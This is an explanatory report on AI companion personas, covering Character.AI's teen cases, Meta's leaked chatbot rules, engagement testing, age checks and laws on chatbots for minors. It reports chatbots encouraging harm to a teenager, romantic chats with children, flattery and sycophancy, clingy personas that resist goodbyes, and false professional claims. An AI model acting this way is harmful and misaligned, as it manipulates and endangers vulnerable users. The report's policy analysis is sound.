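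Anthropic's rule that a model must say it is an AI when someone sincerely asks works particularly well for a large catalogue of characters, and it still allows human characters in fiction. The rule covers every character, including those no reviewer will read, if the provider trains it into the model and ranks it above creators' instructions.

### Character.AI and its young users

In the first known cases involving Character.AI, two children died by suicide. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023 after months of conversations with characters on the service. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

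Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that they had released a dangerous product and marketed it to children. Two Texas families sued in December. One family alleged that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old it could understand why a child might kill parents who limited his screen time. Character.AI added notices that characters aren't real people, directed users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, and introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.

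In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's case proceed. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output, but Conway was not prepared to treat that output as speech at that stage. She also allowed claims about defects in the app's design. The ruling gave other providers reason to think they might be held responsible for a character even when a user had written it. Peralta's family sued in September.

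On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day. It offered them videos, stories and streams with characters instead. This was a more precise change than closing teenagers' accounts, because it removed the private, continuing conversation but kept some of the fiction. But it worked only if the company knew which users were under 18. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's age restrictions as easy to evade with a false birth date, and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still got in.

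Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But the allegations were serious enough for Character.AI to give up a core part of its product for a large group of users, a year after the first lawsuit and nearly two years after the first death. In October 2026, when the company was bankrupt, 40 attorneys general were still raising serious concerns about its safety and privacy practices, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

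### Meta's leaked rules

In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that set standards for the Meta AI assistant and for chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness. They also allowed some statements that demean people for characteristics such as race.

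Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved its chatbot rules, according to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, so the passages about children were apparently not due to a lack of review. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called those passages erroneous and removed them. PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids* reports that Meta also said its policies prohibit sexualised roleplay between adults and minors.

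Meta's general policy forbade sexualising children, but its worked examples permitted romantic conversations with them. People who train or grade a model tend to follow the examples, because those describe the case in front of them. An outsider who had read only the public policy would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and the conflict came to light only through a leak.

Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted teenagers to a smaller set of characters. In October, it announced controls that would let parents block one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready, but that they would keep access to the ordinary Meta AI assistant.

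Meta and Character.AI both began with better filtering for teenagers and ended by removing open-ended character chat for them. Neither has shown publicly that filtering couldn't have worked. But each had a very large catalogue of characters that could behave differently in every conversation, and neither could be sure which users were children, so removing the chats was much easier than making every character safe.

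### The case for letting anyone write a character

The best argument for open creation is that a provider's staff can't foresee what everyone will want. AI Studio's early characters included a photographer's adviser on camera lenses and a chef's guide to local dining customs. A provider offering only six presets would include neither, but a few people may find them more useful than any of the six.

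This freedom matters even more for fiction, because stories contain liars, bullies and murderers, and writers learn by trying out characters that a cautious company would never publish under its own name. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* sums up what young people look for on Character.AI as "feels, fun and finding themselves". If one company's product team approved every character, users would be limited by that team's taste in humour, romance and religion, even if they shared none of it. Groups with unusual interests would probably lose most, since their characters have few users and look strange to outsiders.

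This is a strong argument for allowing many kinds of character, but it doesn't justify everything a platform does with them. A villain can be frightening without sending emails to bring the reader back, and a story loses nothing when its narrator stops claiming to be a licensed psychologist. Providers can therefore allow a wide range of personalities and subjects while holding every character to the same few rules about real danger, false credentials and sincere questions.

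Moderators have to look at conversations as well as descriptions, because the same instructions can produce a good story with one user and encourage another to hurt themselves. They can do much of this by running test conversations, without reading private chats. Popular characters need repeated tests, especially after an edit or a change of model. When moderators make a mistake, creators need an explanation and a quick way to appeal. Otherwise, the odd and unpopular characters that justify open creation will be the first to be removed.

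These duties continue after a provider closes its creation tools. Meta still runs existing AI Studio characters and is moving them to its latest models. Their creators can no longer edit them, so only Meta can correct a character that starts behaving badly on the new model.

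## What social media showed about designing for engagement

The easiest way for a provider to choose between versions of a persona is to see which one people use most. Social media companies have chosen features this way for many years, and researchers and courts have examined the results far more closely than anyone has yet examined AI personas.

### How testing comes to favour features that hold attention

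A product team proposes a change and runs an A/B test, in which software randomly gives some users the new version and others the current one. After a few weeks, the team compares engagement metrics for the two groups. If the new version scores higher, everyone gets it, and the next change is tested against it. Random assignment makes these tests very good at measuring how a change affects the chosen metrics, but they can't detect effects the team doesn't measure.

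Suppose a companion app tests a clingier version of a character, which says it missed the user and sends a message every morning. The app gives each version to 10,000 people. A month later, it also asks them which of their visits were time well spent. These figures are invented:

| | Current character | Clingier character | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits per week | 40,000 | 44,000 | +10% |
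| Share users later call time well spent | 75% | 65% | −10 points |
| Visits users endorse | 30,000 | 28,600 | −5% |
| Visits users don't endorse | 10,000 | 15,400 | +54% |

A team that sees only the first row will release the clingier character. After five successive changes with the same proportional effects, weekly visits would be 61 percent higher, but users would endorse only about 37 percent of those visits. The team could reach this point without anyone wanting a clingy character, because each change would have looked like a modest improvement.

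The data for the second row is also harder to collect. The app logs visits automatically, but someone has to ask people about their time weeks later, and those who have quit may not answer. A rating given right after a reply is easier to collect but can reward flattery, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update illustrates.

### What people use and what they say they want

Facebook's best-known ranking change was meant to improve on time spent as a measure. In January 2018, the company began to favour posts likely to start conversations, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

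In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about Facebook's 2018 change to how it ranked posts in the News Feed. The new formula gave a post one point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. Staff proposed fixes, and Facebook adopted one for political and health content, but Zuckerberg reportedly resisted extending it if that would significantly reduce the interactions the formula measured. Facebook responded that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

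Outsiders can't rerun the company's internal research, so it is weaker evidence about society than about how the company made decisions. Even so, it is a warning for a persona team that plans to measure something like "meaningful conversations" instead of minutes, because a metric that sounds better can still reward the wrong behaviour.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what an engagement algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

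Twitter users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological list. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, and the algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A team judging by time spent would have kept the algorithm's feed, even though users barely preferred it overall and liked its political tweets less.

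Asking people what they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by users' stated preferences, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents. Eder and colleagues found that people trust an assistant more when it shares their opinions, so asking users what persona they want carries a similar risk of producing an assistant that agrees with everything.

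Two newer studies give further evidence of a gap between engagement and preference. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a survey of 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. The platform's algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

The other study suggests that a product can reduce this gap without becoming less enjoyable. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after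 it. The third feed reduced the influence of the most extreme users, and after the election, people assigned to it enjoyed Bluesky more than people assigned to the engagement-based feed. Bluesky's users lean left and the trial lasted only two months, but the result is a reason to test a less clingy persona before assuming it would drive users away.

### Habit and self-control

Habit can also make people use a product more than they want to, even when its content is harmless. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases use tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020, they measured both in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, using an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube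 and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes a day less. Cutting down for a while evidently made it easier to keep using less.

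To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own phones. Most of these limits were hard to override on the spot. With no reward for doing so, 78 percent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, and people were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone happy with their use would have little reason to pay for a tool that restricts it.

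The researchers then combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent of the total. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits decay, whereas the 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott and colleagues on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of people, but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A feature can therefore suit most users and still cause a minority to lose hours they wanted for something else.

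The brief proposes a useful test for telling an engaging feature from an addictive one, which is whether people would choose it in advance. In the morning, someone might look forward to talking with a witty persona but wish it would stop messaging them at midnight. The wit passes the test and the midnight messages fail it, although both increase the number of visits.

### Reminders that hardly changed use

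Social media companies have often responded to concerns about overuse with optional reminders. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. According to court documents described in Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024), average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. A project manager wrote that the feature was meant to improve public trust through media coverage, and that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent". TikTok said the published material relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context.

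Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, introduced in 2021, reached very few people at first because users had to turn it on themselves. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* reports that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to an internal document. Meta had told the public that more than 90 percent of those who turned it on kept it on. Both figures can be true, but the public one doesn't show how few teenagers had tried the feature. Even if every teenager who used it had spent an hour a day less on the app, average use among all teenagers would have fallen by only about a minute a day.

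Testimony in a US trial in August 2026 explained why the reminder stayed optional for so long. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's wellbeing team, said the team had asked to turn it on automatically for younger teenagers. According to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026), he said the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products. A safety feature that works will reduce engagement, so it loses the comparison in the testing loop.

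Meta made Instagram's reminder the default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after launch. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, denied that the company had stalled and said it worked on many safety features. But turning a reminder on by default isn't always enough, since TikTok's prompt was also on by default and barely affected use. Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, also testified that users could dismiss Instagram's reminder with a tap (Fortune, 2026).

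The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked much better than TikTok's, probably because people had chosen them in advance and often couldn't remove them on impulse. The researchers also helped people set limits that matched their own goals, and they expect that just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. A companion app that shows "Time for a break?" over a conversation in progress would probably get a result closer to TikTok's.

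### Trials and regulation in 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old, known as KGM, who said she had become addicted as a child. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands over social media addiction to reach a jury. Both companies appealed the verdict in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026, and its report on YouTube's appeal).

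A larger case, brought by US states against Meta, went to trial in Oakland in August. It ended within about a week of testimony, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case on the same day. Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether Meta had designed its products to addict children.

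*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, AP, 2026) describes terms that go well beyond a reminder. Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily time, enforced pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts. The article also reports that the deal ties these reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. This addresses the risk that a company that reduces engagement on its own will lose young users to a rival that doesn't.

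In Europe, the Commission is using the Digital Services Act, a law that makes large platforms responsible for risks their services create. It has issued three preliminary findings:

| Date in 2026 | Service | What the Commission objects to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll |
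| 6 November | TikTok | A recommendation feed that can lead users into "rabbit holes" |

None of these is a final decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum for Meta at $12 billion. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" and promised to contest it. The November finding, announced in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns what the feed shows people as well as how long it keeps them watching.

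These cases concern features more than individual posts. If streaks and notifications kept a teenager using a persona, an AI provider facing a similar claim could not answer it just by showing that each of the persona's replies was harmless.

### How much harm has social media done?

A verdict or settlement can't resolve the scientific dispute over whether social media is addictive. Mosseri testified in February that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to it, according to Ortutay (2026). The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognizes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues can use the word "addiction" because they define it by behaviour, and people can have a habit they would like to break without being ill.

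The effects on wellbeing are real but mostly small. In one experiment, paying people to cut back improved an overall wellbeing score by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of that came from better concentration, and happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Time limits had no significant effect on the overall score. In two other experiments, giving up Facebook or Instagram for about a month improved wellbeing by 0.09 and 0.05 standard deviations.

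People also get a lot from these products. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion. But the benefit estimates may be too high, because some people stay only to avoid being left out. The brief cites a study by Bursztyn and colleagues in which users valued social media when they considered it alone, but its net benefit turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use it.

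The argument is fiercest over teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replied in *Nature* that studies have mostly found small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. Allcott and colleagues, who studied only adults, suspect that teenagers may have weaker self-control but may also benefit more from entertainment and contact with friends.

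Research has also weakened some claims about algorithms. Milli and colleagues point out that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links. They also note that a large experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's feeds found no significant effect on political polarization within three months.

The evidence that people use social media more than they want to is stronger than the evidence that it makes the average user ill. A provider can decide on a persona before the question about illness is settled. If users say they would rather not have a feature, and it doesn't help them, extra visits are a poor reason to keep it.

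### What carries over to AI personas

AI providers can test personas in almost the same way that social networks test for engagement. A provider can write two system prompts in an afternoon, assign them to users at random and compare return visits. It can vary every sentence a persona writes, whereas a social network mostly chooses among posts other people wrote. Small differences in warmth or curiosity could therefore increase return visits without anyone noticing a new feature.

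Habit probably carries over to AI companions too, although nobody has repeated Allcott and colleagues' experiment with companion users. The nearest evidence is Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, in which the most relationship-seeking models lost some of their appeal while people became sadder at the end of conversations. That is consistent with a gap between wanting and liking, but it doesn't show how many minutes people would choose to cut. A provider could find out by letting companion users set binding limits for the next day and seeing how many do.

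Young users are a concern with both social media and AI companions, and companions may reach them when they have nobody else to talk to. The remedies in the Meta settlement, such as daily caps and quiet school hours, would be simple to apply to a companion.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A chat with an assistant has no feed of strangers' posts, so the finding that engagement ranking spreads political outrage is little help in predicting what an engaging persona would do. The persona seems more likely to hold attention by flattering users or claiming to be lonely than by making them angry. A measure like turning off infinite scroll would also change nothing unless the persona starts conversations itself, because the assistant already waits for the user to reply.

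Social media and AI companions can also be hard to leave for different reasons. Someone who quits Instagram may lose touch with friends who stay. Most assistants have no such network, but a companion can hold years of shared history that the user can't easily take elsewhere.

Subscriptions change the incentive to keep people engaged but don't remove it. A social network that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. An AI company that charges a flat subscription earns the same from ten minutes of use as from ten hours, and it pays for the computing power behind each extra reply, so it has some reason to prefer short, useful conversations. But it still wants people to renew, and they may do so out of attachment even when they no longer enjoy the product. A clingy persona can therefore increase revenue even if the company doesn't track time spent. Companies that sell extra messages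 in companion apps or fund assistants through advertising have a more direct reason to lengthen conversations.

### Promises about time spent

OpenAI has promised not to optimize its models' responses for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit users, a promise aimed directly at this problem. Someone could still spend three hours on a coding project, which a cap on minutes would prevent.

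The promise also leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. It refers to responses, so it doesn't clearly cover a notification schedule or the choice of which features to launch. OpenAI describes it as one of several public commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour to cover its intentions in training and its constraints on deployment. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals could catch a model pleading with a user to stay, but they couldn't show whether OpenAI had chosen between two polite personas based on how often users came back.

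Under a related rule in Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. The rule mainly guides how the model behaves in conversation. A company could train a model to follow it and still choose between product features by counting visits, so the rule isn't fully equivalent to a promise about what the company optimizes.

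Outsiders can check part of either commitment by opening accounts and recording how often a persona asks a follow-up question, sends an unprompted message or resists a goodbye. But a chatbot has no neutral version to compare it with, whereas Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's algorithm with Twitter's chronological feed. To check the rest, researchers would need the provider's A/B test records, including the versions it rejected and the metrics it used to decide each launch.

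Social media companies rarely released such records voluntarily. The public learned about Instagram's 1.8 percent, TikTok's minute and a half and the refusal to turn on a reminder from lawsuits, years after the companies made the decisions. An AI provider that wants people to believe its promise could give independent auditors its own records while it still offers the persona.

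## Age checks and laws on features for minors

A provider can't restrict a persona to adults unless it knows which users are adults. Grok's website did not ask users their age, and young people reportedly got around Character.AI's limits by entering a false birth date. Lawmakers have started to require better checks and to restrict the features a chatbot may use with anyone who might be a child.

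### Four ways to tell minors from adults

The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask. ChatGPT adds safeguards for anyone who gives an age under 18 at sign-up. Few adults would pretend to be 15, since they would only lose features. A provider can therefore usually believe a user who claims to be a minor, but has much less reason to believe one who claims to be an adult.

Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18 from account and usage signals. OpenAI began rolling it out on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. If the system estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT restricts romantic, sexual and violent role-play and material such as gore and dangerous viral challenges.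 It applies the same restrictions when the estimate is uncertain, which presumably happens most often with new accounts because they have little history.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can regain full access through an identity check, in which an outside company called Persona uses a selfie to confirm their age. A selfie is stronger evidence of age than usage patterns, but adults have to give an image of their face to another company. The check also covers only the person who takes it, so a parent who passes on a shared account unlocks full access for the children too.

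Parental controls help only if parents set them up. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory, and get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. But parents often underestimate how much their children use AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 40 percent of French 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26 percent. Sixteen percent of that age group regularly used AI companions, although most of these services set a minimum age of 13. Only 32 percent of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use.

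### What an error rate means for a billion users

OpenAI's age prediction at times mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The report was about an adult mode that OpenAI has since postponed indefinitely. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate up to 12 million of them could have been using the adult version. The number would be lower if some of those teenagers had given their true age. OpenAI has continued to refine its age prediction.

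A provider can reduce this number by making the check stricter, but it will then misclassify more adults as minors. A prediction system typically gives each account a score, and the provider chooses the score above which it treats the user as a minor. The table shows three possible cutoffs, assuming 1.1 billion adult users, roughly ChatGPT's weekly total minus the minors. The 12 percent in the first row comes from reporting, and the other rates are invented.

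| Setting | Minors missed | Minors who get the adult version | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults who get the teen version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 12% | 12 million | 5% | 55 million |
| Medium | 6% | 6 million | 10% | 110 million |
| Strict | 2% | 2 million | 20% | 220 million |

Moving from the loose setting to medium protects 6 million more minors and restricts 55 million more adults, or about nine adults for each minor. Moving from medium to strict protects another 4 million minors and restricts another 110 million adults, or about 28 for each minor. Even at the medium setting, more than half of the people in the teen version would be adults. Because there are eleven adults for every minor, even a fairly accurate system will restrict many adults.

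The provider is also likely to hear only about adults mistaken for minors, who will complain or take a selfie to prove their age when they lose a feature. A 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to report it. A team that judges its age check by complaints will therefore tend to loosen it. To find out how many minors the check misses, the team needs a sample of accounts whose owners' ages it has confirmed another way.

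The strictness of an age check should depend on the feature it protects. An emoji setting doesn't need one. If a provider's check fails to identify 12 percent of minors, the provider should expect many children to reach a persona that initiates sexual role-play.

### What OpenAI changes for teenagers

The Under-18 Principles that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025 apply to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI bases them on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. The model should refuse to take part in immersive sexual or violent role-play and refuse to help a teenager conceal dangerous behaviour. If a teenager is in immediate danger, it should urge them to contact emergency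 services or a crisis line.

The August 2026 revision deals more directly with the relationship between a teenager and the assistant. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or consciousness, or call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

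An adult who asks ChatGPT for a devoted girlfriend can get an affectionate character but not an exclusive relationship. ChatGPT should not play that character for a 16-year-old. Even a platonic best friend would break the August rules, because the character would call itself a friend. ChatGPT can still be kind to the 16-year-old and help him work out what to say to someone he likes.

OpenAI offers teenagers simple customization such as accent colours and voice variations, which don't change what the model claims about itself. Warmth is harder to handle because it can imply that the assistant has feelings. "I'm so happy for you" does this, while "That's great news" is warm without making any claim about the assistant. A model trained on human conversation will tend to produce phrases like the first, so a reviewer would have to check any friendly preset for teenagers at this level of detail.

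OpenAI has also begun to publish the results of under-18 tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It says these tests cover areas such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Emotional dependence, which is much harder to test, is not on that list, although it was a main subject of the August revision.

### Which assistants the laws cover

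Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. New York, which already had one of these laws, added a much stricter one for minors when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October. The European Union's KIDS Act is still a proposal. The Commission published it on 17 September and has been inviting comments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*).

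| Law | Takes effect | Assistants covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, Hawaii, New York (first law) | In force | Mainly humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship |
| Georgia, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | 2027 | Mainly humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions |
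| New York S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Nearly all generative chatbots, with narrow exceptions |
| EU KIDS Act | Not yet law | AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use |

The five states with broader wording probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers them more clearly, because its definition includes any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The bill exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other subjects, so a homework helper that will also discuss a teenager's breakup would not be exempt.

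The KIDS Act would give companion chatbots and general chatbots the same duties. The British government similarly wants to put an age limit on chatbots designed for sexual relationships or role-play and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for minors on other chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation*.

This wide scope fits the evidence on how people use these products. In Kirk and colleagues' British trial, most adults who had sought companionship or emotional support from AI had used a general assistant, and very few had used a dedicated companion. A law limited to products sold as companions would miss most of those conversations. But a wide scope also applies rules written for romantic companions to general assistants that millions of teenagers use for schoolwork.

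### Who has to check users' ages

Most of the state companion laws protect minors only if the provider knows, or has good reason to think, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, although Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features.

Under S9051B, a provider may offer a restricted feature only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to establish that they aren't one. A provider that never checks therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know. This in effect reverses the default. As Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, every user gets the child's version until proven an adult.

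A provider can accept users' word that they are minors, but not that they are adults. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it. The attorney general can issue further rules, so providers can't yet be sure that age prediction will be enough on its own. Adults who refuse every check will still have the restricted version, however accurate the methods are.

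The KIDS Act would treat chatbots more leniently than social media. It would generally ban children under 13 from holding accounts on certain social platforms, allow supervised accounts at 13 and 14, and let teenagers open their own from 15. Children under 13 could still use chatbots and companions if a parent allowed it through parental tools. According to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, its members had wanted a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed.

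Galissaire questions whether evidence supports this difference. Among the French teenagers surveyed, 59 percent of those who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 percent of those who used general assistants. The Commission's approach also depends on parents, who often didn't know how much their children used AI, according to the same survey.

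### What the laws restrict

All twelve state companion laws require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Oregon also requires providers to draw on clinical best practice when deciding what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral.

Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. These generally block sexually explicit content, prevent manipulative engagement such as points or rewards, forbid chatbots to discourage children from seeking adults' help, and give parents control over privacy and screen time. Rules like these would make it hard to offer minors features like the streaks that unlock clothing on Grok's Ani. Several laws also bar chatbots from claiming to be mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other licensed professionals,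 including dietitians and lawyers.

The laws also differ in what a provider has to prove. Most of the state companion laws require reasonable measures, so a company can defend itself by showing how it tested and limited a persona. Connecticut bans offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, so a company also has to consider what a determined teenager could get the character to do. New York's S9051B focuses on the features themselves, mostly on what the chatbot generates "at any point" during an interaction. Its twelve categories are grouped below, with examples of personas they might affect.

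| Restricted for minors in New York | Persona that might be affected |
| --- | --- |
| Seeming to be human, alive or emotional; deceiving minors about being a machine | Abraham Lincoln, for a history lesson |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user; other companionship features that the attorney general adds | A best friend or a personal tutor |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | An encouraging study partner |
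| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Any persona with memory |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol misuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | A possessive boyfriend |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | A character that resists goodbyes |
| Sexually explicit material | An erotic companion |

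Some of these rules take almost nothing useful away from users, since no tutor or fictional villain needs to tell a child to keep their conversations secret. Others could affect useful products. The first category covers fictional characters as well as real deception, so a chatbot that plays Lincoln, or a shopkeeper for French practice, might break the law even if the student asked for the role and knows the chatbot is an AI. Anthropic's rule that Claude must admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks would allow both roles.

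Developers can adapt to the restriction on opinions fairly easily in schoolwork. If a student asks which of two opening sentences is better, the AI can say "The second is clearer because it names the problem" instead of "I love the second one," which sounds like a personal opinion. The first reply is advice about the writing, so the student loses nothing useful. A persona that appeals to users because of its strong tastes, such as a sarcastic film critic, would be harder to adapt.

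The KIDS Act has a narrower test for relationships. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, it would require providers to avoid features and behaviour that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the effect more broadly, saying chatbots could no longer act as human friends to minors (Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). As Roeingh reads it, the proposal doesn't ban companionship itself. A fictional friend who encouraged a child to go to football practice might therefore be legal in Europe but not in New York.

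Providers would also have to assess risks before release, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games could not turn on a built-in chatbot automatically for minors or display it prominently to them. This would affect many children, since 23 percent of French 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI built into social media.

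### When forgetting is dangerous

Lawmakers restrict memory because it can make a chatbot seem like someone who knows the child. Memory also lets a company accumulate sensitive information, a concern the Commission raises in its proposal. But it can protect children too. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Under S9051B, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

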